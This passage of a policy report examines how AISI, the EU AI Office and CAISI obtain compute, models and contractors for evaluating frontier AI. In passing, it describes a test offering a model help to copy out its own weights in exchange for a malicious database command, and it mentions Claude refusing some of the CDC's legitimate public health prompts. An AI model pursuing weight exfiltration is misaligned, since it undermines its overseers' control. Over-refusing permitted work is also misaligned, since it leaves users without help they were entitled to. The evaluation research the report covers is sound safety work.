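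AISI has also given others time on the machine. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used time obtained through AISI to train open-weight Nvidia models with 30, 120 and 550 billion weights for *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. At two bytes each, the largest model's weights alone would fill more than a terabyte. The paper tests whether a model that learns from harmful examples can also learn to confine the harmful behaviour to one specially marked context. With the 120-billion-weight model, the method cut the rate of risky advice outside that context to 21%, from 49% in a comparison model. The result did not hold reliably for the smaller and larger models, and a simpler method, telling the model during training to behave badly, worked better.

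AISI could run the largest open-weight models in-house on Isambard-AI. The machine's chips are grouped into 1,362 nodes of four, each with 864 gigabytes of memory, including 384 gigabytes of GPU memory. A trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight would fit in the GPU memory of three nodes. Open-weight models matter more as they catch up with closed ones. On hacking tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

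Supercomputers suit evaluations less well than training. They traditionally use batch scheduling, in which a user submits a job and it starts when enough chips are free. That works for a training run, but an agent test needs a model that stays available for hours or days while other programs send it requests. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues designed Isambard-AI for interactive use as well as batch jobs. But DSIT also plans to buy cloud capacity for AIRR because it considers the cloud better for sudden bursts of demand and for inference, which make up most of an evaluator's needs.

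Isambard-AI's processors use the Arm design, but much ordinary server software is built for Intel-type processors, so AISI may have to rebuild some of its simulated company networks. Alternatively, it could run them elsewhere and connect them to a model on Isambard-AI in Bristol.

Security is harder still on a machine that hundreds of outsiders use. The paper *Isambard-AI* lists state-sponsored hackers and corporate espionage among the threats. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024) explains that the machine has to serve open research while meeting AISI's compliance and security requirements. Cloud companies usually separate their customers with virtual machines, but Isambard-AI gives programs direct use of the hardware for speed, so its engineers could not easily do the same and had to develop their own method. HPE was still presenting new work on isolating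 users at the 2026 summit. It is unclear whether AISI runs its most sensitive tests, such as those on biological weapons, on Isambard-AI.

The Bristol supercomputer is nearly useless for closed models, however many chips it has, because AISI doesn't have the weights and depends on the companies' goodwill. A minister told the House of Lords that AISI was among a handful of organisations to get access to both Mythos and Fable before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Three months later, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI regained access after 17 days.

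Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues pointed out the gap before Isambard-AI existed. Their *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* recommended that AIRR provide API access to leading models along with compute, so that academics could scrutinise such models more directly than by building their own.

Another option is to put the closed model on hardware that neither side fully controls. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial of this by AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. They used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that can prove which program it ran. Anthropic supplied a model and AISI supplied questions about biology. Both approved the test code in advance, and the enclave ran only that code, so Anthropic never saw the questions and AISI never saw the weights. After setup, the test took less than two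 hours. The method would need scaling up for the largest models, and it still depends on the company's consent.

### Inspect: software that AISI wrote itself

A test in Inspect, AISI's testing framework, consists of a set of tasks, a procedure the model follows to attempt them, and a rule for scoring the results. Inspect sends the tasks to the model, lets an agent use tools in a sealed environment if the test requires it, and records every step.

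O'Brien and colleagues used Inspect for all six of their tests of general misbehaviour. One consists of 313 forbidden requests, and a second model grades the answers. Another casts the model as a customer service agent and offers to help it copy its own weights to the outside if it runs a malicious database command. A program scores this test by looking for signs of that action. Researchers can run these two very different tests with the same software and read the records in the same format.

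Inspect can also run the same test on an open-weight model on AISI's own chips or on a closed model through its developer's API. AISI needs this to compare the two fairly.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, now use Inspect. They would like it to become the industry standard, which they think would lower costs for new testing firms and give British ones an advantage. AISI would then have to maintain it for a whole industry, which they accept would take sustained government support. An error in a widely shared framework can also distort several countries' results at once, although anyone can inspect the code and report faults.

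AISI does not appear to have published what Inspect cost. Ten engineers at £150,000 each, including overheads, would cost £1.5 million a year, or about 2% of AISI's budget. A commercial licence might well be cheaper, but owning the software lets AISI change it without renegotiating a contract when tests change, as happened when tests of agents replaced simple questions. It also gives AISI some protection against vendor lock-in, because if a contractor writes a test in Inspect, AISI can run that test itself or hand it to a different contractor the following year. A supplier with its own closed platform could charge AISI for every later change.

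### Budget and outside contracts

AISI says it has £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. The funding is about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound, close to the $84 million that IFP thinks CAISI needs and more than eight times what Congress allowed CAISI for 2026. AISI lists its supercomputer access separately from this money. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, but it does not state the period the money covers. If spread over three years, the money would raise AISI's annual budget by about 60%.

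Some of the budget goes to outside specialists. The taskforce had 11 partner organisations by October 2023, in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, according to Hogarth (2023). AISI is not a separate legal body, so its department is the buyer named in its contracts and the public notices about them. No total for AISI's outside contracts appears to be public.

The Procurement Act 2023 has governed new purchases since February 2025. For a central department, the full rules apply to most contracts worth more than about £135,000 including VAT. If AISI wanted a firm to build a set of hacking tests for £500,000, its department would normally have to run a full competition and publish notices from the tender to the signed contract. The department can design the stages itself, for example by having bidders build a sample test before the final round. It can instead order through an existing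 framework contract. If only one supplier has the technical ability, it can buy from that supplier directly, but it usually has to publish its reasons first.

Much of AISI's work may fall outside these rules. The Act exempts contracts purely for research and development meant to benefit the public, and contracts the buyer decides to exempt in the interests of national security. Grants to researchers are not procurement. These routes are quicker and keep details of weapons tests out of public notices, but they leave outsiders with less evidence of whom AISI pays and how it chose them. This matters because the field is so small that evaluators often work for the companies AISI tests.

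The largest purchase behind AISI's work was Isambard-AI, which the University of Bristol, not AISI, bought before the Act took effect. The university completed the competition in about a month, though the process can easily take a year.

AISI's position inside a department also has drawbacks, because government reorganisations can disrupt its work. In July 2026 the government was merging its science department into a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, expected the change to take 12 months, or "three generations of frontier AI models", and asked for assurances that AISI would keep its momentum.

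### The government's reasons, and who else gains

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that developers' own safety research follows no common standard, and that only governments can run some national security tests because these require very sensitive knowledge. These are reasons to have a public tester, but they don't show where it should get its chips. In its roadmap, DSIT argues that AISI needs reliable compute in trusted surroundings to work independently and at scale, and that domestic machines protect sensitive data and keep running when international supply fails. This independence covers only the hardware, as the 17 days without new models showed.

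Public spending on compute can also strengthen the companies that already dominate the market. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, draws on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts in several countries. Davies and Vipra consider machines built specifically for AI, such as AIRR's, a good way to support safety research, but warn that these can entrench monopolies unless governments also act to shape the market. Vouchers for commercial cloud services are more obviously risky, because they may just subsidise the dominant companies. Davies and Vipra recommend protecting compute policy from industry lobbying, using procurement as part of a wider industrial strategy, and considering conditions on who may use the machines.

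The evidence for this warning comes from interviews and policy documents and does not measure how much suppliers have gained. AIRR still fits the warning quite well. At launch, 84% of its chips came from Nvidia, and using them requires Nvidia's software. The Isambard summit included a programme for small companies, run in partnership with Nvidia, with talks on Nvidia's start-up scheme and model-training tools. Researchers who learn those tools on a public machine will probably want Nvidia chips again.

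DSIT has promised to buy from a wide range of suppliers, and the government has a separate £1.1 billion AI hardware plan. A wider range would reduce the dependence on Nvidia, but AISI's engineers would have to adapt their software to each type of chip. For example, a team whose programs run only on Nvidia chips could do little with time on Dawn's Intel chips.

AISI's dependence on Nvidia raises a concern besides price. Nvidia also develops open-weight models, including the ones O'Brien and colleagues trained, so AISI may have to judge the models of the company that makes most of its chips.

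## The EU AI Office: buying evaluations as a service

The EU AI Office has the legal powers that CAISI and AISI lack. It can demand access to a company's model for testing, and a company that refuses risks a large fine. But the Office depends on contractors for much of the testing. In 2025 it set out to buy about €9 million worth of tests, expert advice and evaluation software.

The Office is part of DG CONNECT, the digital policy department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on how regulators learn under the AI Act, calls it a "quasi-agency" because it has a regulator's duties without legal independence. Office staff do the work, and the Commission makes the formal decisions, such as imposing a fine.

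### The power to open up a model

The Office can demand information from a company under Article 91 of the AI Act and test the company's model under Article 92. The European Commission's official online text, *Article 92*, gives two grounds for a test. The Office may check whether a company is complying when the information the company has supplied is insufficient. It may also investigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, in particular after a formal alert from the act's scientific panel. The words "in particular" allow the Office to investigate without an alert, although Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats an alert as the trigger. The Office must consult a board of member-state representatives before testing on either ground.

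The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing and can request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026). The Commission can also require a company to reduce a risk. It can go further and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to a recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

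Article 92 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The EU had amended the AI Act on 8 July through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which *MARLA* (2026), another paper on regulatory learning, lists as Regulation 2026/1744. The official online text marks every passage that the Omnibus changed, and Article 92 has no marks.

The Commission settled the practical details on 20 July in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can ask for a model's weights, access to the machines that host it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can set a minimum speed and throughput, and the company may not impose limits that materially impede the test. Private testers who share a capped API connection have no such remedy. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the testers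 do. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a breach.

The power to set throughput reduces the amount of computing the Office needs. CAISI has to find a host for Chinese open-weight models, whereas the Commission can require a company to use its own chips to run its model for the testers. The article on access does not specify who pays, and long agent tests are expensive enough for this to matter. Testers would also struggle to confirm that the logs are off without inspecting the hosting machines. A foreign developer that gives its weights away and earns little in Europe may ignore the order.

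### What the Commission set out to buy

The Commission began looking for contractors more than a year before Article 92 applied. Its tender notice, titled *Artificial Intelligence Act*, has six lots that companies can bid for separately. Five cover one type of risk each. The sixth covers an "agentic evaluation interface", which includes software for testing agents, support with cloud infrastructure, and a method for running many kinds of benchmark.

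The contractors for the five risk lots have similar tasks. They hold workshops with the Office to work out how a model could cause harm and what level of capability should cause alarm. They then build new tests that are "private to the Commission", adapt existing public ones, and write a standard procedure and report template. On request, they run larger studies, including red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to make it misbehave, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. They also brief the Office regularly on new models and incidents.

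*Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) listed the value of each lot, using figures from an advance notice. SamuelK worked for a firm that helps companies bid for EU contracts.

| Lot | Subject | Planned value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control over AI systems | €1.8 million |
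| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software for testing agents | €1.08 million |

These add up to €9.08 million, the same total that Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported at that stage. A Romanian listing of the final notice, licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), gives €9.33 million, so the value of at least one lot probably rose by the time bidding opened. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*.

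The contracts whose length is known last about three years. If all six run that long, the tender costs about €3.1 million a year, or roughly 4% of AISI's annual budget, though this excludes what the Office pays its own staff. The cyber lot looks especially small, since it would have to cover three years with about the same amount that NIST agreed to pay Analygence for one year's work on hacking tasks.

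### Who won, and how long it took

The AI safety non-profit FAR.AI leads the group that won the CBRN lot. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for red-teaming on the manipulation lot.

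Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had helped the Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose AI, won the sociotechnical lot. It works with the research organisation TNO, three other firms or non-profits, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The lead contractors for the other four lots are harder to trace.

SamuelK had complained that EU contracts for AI work usually went to the same consultants, who knew the paperwork but not the subject. SamuelK's firm had an interest in saying so, since it wanted AI safety groups as clients. The two known results are mixed, with one lot going to specialists and the other to an established consultancy with academic partners. SamuelK also advised organisations with fewer than 15 staff to find a partner, and all bidders to have at least one substantial past project. These were rules of thumb, not the tender's official criteria, but they help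 explain why small specialist groups would bid together.

The Commission published the final notice on 10 July 2025 and set a deadline of 25 August. Technopolis held its first meeting with the Office in January 2026, and FAR.AI announced its selection on 2 February. The purchase took about six months from notice to the start of work, which is reasonable for a public tender. But at the pace Tarassenko described to the House of Lords, one or two generations of leading models would have come out in that time.

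The first usable tests may have arrived soon afterwards, because some already existed. SecureBio is supplying ready-made tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and will build others to fill gaps (SecureBio, 2026). New tests take longer because the contractors must first agree with the Office on which scenarios matter. None of the three organisations gave a delivery date. They had about seven months before the Office's enforcement powers began.

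The Commission has since given itself quicker ways to hire testers. Under the July 2026 rules it can draw up a standing list of experts through an open call and then choose from the list without another competition. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. An ordinary tender, like the one in 2025, remains possible. (EU law also allows pre-commercial procurement, in which a public body pays several firms to develop competing prototypes.)

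### Rules on conflicts of interest

When the European Commission appoints an expert for an Article 92 evaluation, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company. It must also consider any contracts the expert has had with the company under examination, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, stay independent throughout the appointment, keep business secrets and maintain proper security. The company under examination can object to an expert, and the Commission can dismiss one whose independence is in serious doubt.

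The Commission must take an expert's recent contract with an AI company into account, but the contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. A strict ban might leave few people to appoint, since so many evaluators also work for the companies. However, the looser rule gives a company facing a €300 million fine a reason to challenge the expert's independence.

These rules did not exist when FAR.AI and Technopolis started work. They cover experts who carry out an evaluation on the Commission's behalf, so they may not cover a contractor who only writes a test. This could matter in a dispute, because whoever writes a test largely determines what it can find.

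### What the Office keeps when the contractors leave

The Office should end up with a set of private tests and a written procedure for running them. This is better than buying only reports, because staff can rerun the tests on next year's models. The reporting template should also let them compare work by different contractors. But someone has to fix the tests when a new model breaks the software or can score well without doing the task, and the people who know the tests best work for the contractor. An open framework such as Inspect would make it easier to change contractors, as it does for AISI.

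Some tests will not belong to the Office alone. SecureBio already had its virology test, and it has a contract with CAISI for biological evaluations. Sharing a supplier keeps the two governments from each paying for the same basic work and makes their results easier to compare, but it carries the same risk of shared errors as a common test framework.

It is harder for a regulator than for a testing body to keep test questions secret, because a company has the right to defend itself. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow it at least 21 days to reply. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can then normally see the full documents on the Commission's file, but may not pass them on. The Commission can withhold some documents in exceptional cases, and its internal documents are exempt, but it would be awkward to fine a company over a test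 that its experts could not examine. Once they have examined it, the Commission may have to stop relying on those questions in case they reach the company.

The same right of defence makes repeatability more important. AISI can publish an estimate and revise it later, but the Commission may have to justify its result before the EU's courts, against a company that knows the model far better. It will need records of every run and staff who can explain why the score means what the contractor claims.

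The Office has some such staff. After news of Anthropic's Mythos model, Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports the Commission's answer that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, and that most of that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The unit should therefore be better at checking the cyber contractor's work than at judging a virology test.

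*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) nevertheless concludes that the Office is probably understaffed. It attributes this to uncompetitive pay, slow recruitment and pressure to balance nationalities, partly on the basis of press reports from 2025. Using contractors only partly avoids the pay problem. They can set their own salaries, but the Office still needs staff good enough to catch the contractors' mistakes.

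### Computing for the tests

The sixth lot includes cloud support, but its budget cannot buy much computing. If the contractor spent the whole €1.08 million on GPUs at $3 an hour, with a euro worth $1.15, it would get about 414,000 GPU-hours, or 16 GPUs running for three years. That would leave nothing for software, the lot's main purpose. Sixteen H100s have just enough memory to run one trillion-weight model.

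This may be enough for testing closed models, but it is not enough for retraining large open-weight models to see whether their safeguards survive. Closed models run on the company's machines, so the cloud only has to run the test software and the simulated networks that agents work in, and much of that needs no GPUs. Time on EuroHPC, the network of supercomputers that the EU runs jointly with member states, would suit the retraining much as Isambard-AI suits AISI's work, and would bring similar problems.

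### The argument over a separate agency

Pavlidis (2025), in *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency*, argues for a stronger EU body dedicated to AI. Such an agency could assess risks better, make policy more coherent and help with international cooperation. Pavlidis also argues that it would serve the EU's aim of technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign technology. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*, reported on a broader proposal for one agency to make the EU's digital rules work in practice.

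Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, gives a more political reason for independence. The Commission negotiates trade with the United States while enforcing rules against American companies, so the US can threaten tariffs to make it back down. Bruegel models this as a game in which the EU gains 2 and the US loses 1 when a rule is enforced, and each side loses 3 in a trade war. If the Commission believes the threat, it does nothing, because enforcing the rule would give it 2 − 3 = −1 and doing nothing gives it 0. An independent agency would enforce the rule anyway. The US would then lose 1 if it accepted this and 4 if it retaliated, so it would have no reason to carry out the threat.

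In the model, the US cares only about the case at hand. But a government might retaliate at a loss to frighten other regulators, or press the EU to change the law. Bruegel itself mentions that the US threatened Britain in January 2026 over an investigation by Ofcom, a communications regulator that ministers do not control.

Despite this argument, Bruegel recommends creating an agency for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and leaving the AI Act with the Commission for now because AI law is still changing too fast. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act had no rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission proposed amending the act through the Digital Omnibus before it was fully in force. During such changes, the people who enforce the law can help those who redraft it, and a separate agency would move them out of the Commission. EU case law also limits how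 much discretion the Commission can hand to an agency, although Bruegel considers this less of a problem for the AI Act because much of the work is technical.

An agency would also take years to set up. The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority, established in June 2024, expects to need about four years to become fully operational. The AI Act requires a 2029 review of whether enforcement needs an agency. If the EU waited for that review and then took four years to set up the agency, it would be ready in 2033 at the earliest.

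An agency might not be better equipped than the Office, either. AISI is well equipped even though it is part of a government department. EU agencies generally hire under the same staff rules as the Commission, so independence alone would do little to raise pay. An agency might help with funding, however. The anti-money-laundering authority charges fees to the firms it supervises, whereas the AI Act requires none from makers of general-purpose models.

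Under the Digital Services Act, large platforms pay an annual fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. A company with a profit of €100 billion would pay up to €50 million a year, more than five times the value of the 2025 tender. A developer that makes a loss would pay nothing, however advanced its models, so a fee for AI companies would need a different basis, such as revenue or computing used. The EU would have to amend the AI Act to introduce such a fee, but it would not need a new agency, because the Commission already collects the platform fee.

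## Models and computing supplied by the companies under scrutiny

Unlike the EU AI Office, CAISI has no legal power to demand a model. For closed or unreleased American models, it therefore depends on the developer's consent, and usually on the developer's computing as well.

The computing that companies supply can be worth more than CAISI's own budget for computing. If a company charges customers $10 per million tokens for its best model, one set of hacking tests with AISI's larger token budget, which uses 50 billion tokens, would cost $500,000. Testing one model that thoroughly in six areas of risk would cost $3 million, and Congress allowed CAISI $10 million for all of 2026. It is unclear who pays for the tokens in CAISI's tests, but a centre with that budget could not pay list prices for long.

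### CAISI's agreements with developers

The first agreements date from August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give the institute access to new models before and after release. In early May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the new agreements cover evaluations before release and "targeted research", and that the partnerships now reflect the AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary's instructions.

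CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. The number is hard to interpret because evaluations vary widely in length and most of CAISI's results are unpublished.

CAISI also studies versions of models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). A tester who asks a finished model how to make a pathogen may learn only that it refuses, but the government also needs to know what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards. Safeguards can also interfere with ordinary public health work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic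 helped fix the problem. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the dispute discussed below, describes this episode.

Nextgov reported that CAISI would test the models in classified environments, where its staff can use secret knowledge about weapons in their questions. This also benefits the companies, which cannot easily get such knowledge elsewhere. One purpose of the agreements is to help companies improve their products voluntarily, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Companies also get one main government contact for testing and can tell customers that government experts have examined their models.

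The text of the agreements does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot know exactly what a company may refuse. Since the agreements are voluntary, a company could probably hold back a model, allow only a few days for testing, or decline to supply a version without safeguards. CAISI also has to trust that the version it tests is the one the company will sell. It can test again after release, but the public will already have the model.

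### Dollar deals and donated computing

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other federal agencies, has obtained AI products for almost nothing. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 each for a year, and Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1. Google then set its price at 47 cents per agency until the end of 2026, and xAI set its price at 42 cents until March 2027. OpenAI's original year has ended, Google's price will soon expire, and it is unclear what agencies will pay afterwards. By then many agency employees will have built their work around these products, which will give the companies more bargaining power than they had in 2025.

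The deals are not much use for testing because they supply finished office products with the usual safeguards, while a tester needs high volume and sometimes a model without safeguards. But they have given CAISI another job. In March 2026 it agreed to help GSA evaluate the models on USAi, the platform where federal staff can try AI products (NIST, *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*, 2026). GSA said that CAISI will provide tools and advice on choosing benchmarks, and that the two agencies will write checklists for others to use. This gives companies that want federal customers a reason to stay on good terms with CAISI, which may be the closest thing CAISI has to leverage.

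Companies have given far more computing to scientists than to testers. The Genesis Mission is an Energy Department programme to speed up research with AI. On 8 October 2026 the White House announced that 11 partners had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to the programme's consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, together 71% of the total. Anthropic and Google also contributed.

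A compute credit works like a gift voucher for a company's chips or models. Companies usually count credits at their own list prices, so a billion dollars in credits costs the donor less than a billion. Credits can generally be used only with the company that issued them, so researchers who accept them risk vendor lock-in.

The $5.7 million a year that IFP's fully equipped CAISI would spend on compute is about a quarter of one per cent of the pledge. The companies could easily give that much, but CAISI would then rely on computing from the companies whose products it tests.

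### What an agency may accept

US law restricts gifts to agencies mainly to protect Congress's control of spending. Under the Antideficiency Act, an agency may not accept "voluntary services" unless another law allows it or an emergency threatens life or property. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act requires officials who receive money for the government to pay it into the Treasury. Without these rules, an agency could do work that Congress had declined to fund, or accept free work from a company that later demanded payment.

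The exceptions are broad. The Government Accountability Office has long held that an agency may accept free services if the provider agrees in writing beforehand not to seek payment. Congress has also given many agencies the power to accept gifts, including the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. Federal laboratories can sign cooperative research agreements under which a company contributes staff, equipment or services. The $1 deals avoid much of the problem because even a token price makes the transaction a purchase under a contract.

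CAISI can therefore probably accept free access to models legally, but the rules do much less to limit the influence this could give the companies. Federal ethics rules generally bar an evaluator from accepting a $25 lunch from a company affected by their work, but the agency may be able to accept $500,000 worth of tokens from the same company.

Congress could make such support easier by passing the EPIC Act, as IFP recommends. The act would create a NIST Foundation, a non-profit that could take money from industry and philanthropies for NIST's work, including CAISI's. IFP envisions the foundation supporting fellowships and partnerships, and says CAISI would still need appropriations for its core work. A foundation could pool the gifts so that no single company paid for a particular project. But if most of the money came from a few AI developers, they could still threaten to stop giving.

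### How AI reached seven American cities

Free and cheap supply has already weakened scrutiny in local government. Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities, mostly in technology departments, between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025). They also read the purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates they could get from the cities. They concluded that most AI arrived without a formal competition, through free subscriptions, donations, small purchases on government payment cards, and "piggyback" contracts, in which a city adopts a deal that another government has negotiated.

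Cities decide how closely to examine a purchase by its price. Below a threshold that varies by city, employees can buy what they like. One procurement director said the thresholds were a way to find the riskiest projects by dollar value. This may work for school buses, but a free AI tool can still do harm. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its supplier. An IT manager there said the department could hardly see what others bought below the threshold. Another city closed this gap by centrally reviewing every deal with a company, including donations.

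When cities did ask questions, suppliers often withheld details of their training data or of how accurate their systems were for different groups of people. One supplier called basic performance figures "proprietary", and the city abandoned the purchase because its policy gave the reviewer authority to refuse it. Elsewhere, reviewers lacked that authority, and many purchases went ahead without the information.

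Johnson and colleagues based the word "most" on what interviewees told them and did not set out to count purchases. They started with their own contacts in four cities, who introduced them to people in three more, and they acknowledge that the sample leans towards large cities. They did not interview suppliers or residents. Their broad definition of AI includes older predictive tools such as gunshot detectors.

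Even so, the weakness they found would affect any agency that ties scrutiny to price, because a $1 model falls below every threshold. A testing body also has less choice than a city, which can refuse one supplier and choose another. If CAISI has to test Mythos, it can't substitute another company's model.

### Who had Mythos in April

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it would provide Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, for defensive cybersecurity work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. It also committed substantial resources to securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers. Press reports in the court's file from around that time said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying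 the model.

IFP reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power grids, hospitals and other essential services, still had no access weeks after release. The delay matters because defenders have limited time before attackers get a similar model. AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks, so a six-week delay would use up roughly a fifth to a third of that time.

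IFP does not explain the delay, and it is unclear whether or when CISA got the model. Anthropic may have put other agencies first. But CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security, whose leaders had ordered firewall blocks on Anthropic's tools in early March, so the government may have caused some of the delay.

### The government cuts itself off from Claude

Those firewall blocks were part of a dispute over how the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) could use Claude under its contracts. The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It said its training and testing had shown that Claude was not safe for either use.

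On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months to phase it out at agencies such as the Defense Department. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to designate the company a supply chain risk, which lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. GSA removed the company from USAi and from its main purchasing schedule the same day. The table lists what several agencies did and how court rulings have affected those actions.

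| Agency | What it did in February and March | Legal position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GSA | Removed Anthropic from USAi and its purchasing schedule | Restored Anthropic after a March injunction |
| Treasury, Homeland Security | Ended or blocked staff use of Claude | District court ruled these orders unlawful |
| National Nuclear Security Administration (part of the Energy Department) | Paused work that used Claude and sent Anthropic stop-work orders | District court ruled the Energy Department's orders unlawful |
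| Commerce Department | Some offices removed Anthropic's products | District court found unlawful retaliation, but no final decision by Commerce to stop using Claude |
| Defense Department | Gave its units 180 days to remove Claude and barred it from contractors' defence work | May exclude Claude under a second law; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Trump's order made no exception for testing. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, but it is unclear whether CAISI was among the offices that removed Claude. The pause at the National Nuclear Security Administration may have been more serious for testing, because few other parts of government know enough about nuclear weapons to judge whether a model's answers about them are dangerous.

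CAISI was testing Mythos that spring despite the ban, according to AllMind's news summary *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model*. CAISI probably did not have to defy the ban, because a federal judge in California had suspended it on 26 March, before Anthropic announced the model's release. GSA restored Anthropic to USAi and the purchasing schedule after the injunction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

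The same judge, Rita Lin, ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. But the Defense Department had also designated the company a supply chain risk under a second law, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The decision lets the department keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority accepted that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from performing certain national security tasks. The dissenting judge said that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain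 risk* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For now, civilian agencies may use Claude and the Defense Department may exclude it.

The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, sided with the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an armed force faces when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses. That worry is reasonable for someone who relies on a model in combat, but it has little bearing on a testing body, which needs to study the model rather than use it to carry out a mission.

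In this case the government cut off its own access, over a dispute unrelated to testing. People who worry about dependence on AI companies usually imagine the company withdrawing its model instead. The dispute could also make companies less candid. Anthropic had told a customer what its model could not safely do, and lost access to much of the federal market for a month. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned the district court that the punishment would discourage open discussion of AI's risks. Anthropic has shown little sign of this and went on to brief agencies about Mythos, but a less outspoken company might quietly tell CAISI less.

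### Making the supply more dependable

Congress could require developers to give CAISI access, as the EU has done for its AI Office. Companies could then no longer refuse a test because they were busy or disliked the last result. The White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments, such as the safety accord on "super intelligence" that six companies signed on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Two of the signatories, Meta and Nvidia, were not among the five companies in CAISI's agreements of 2024 and May 2026.

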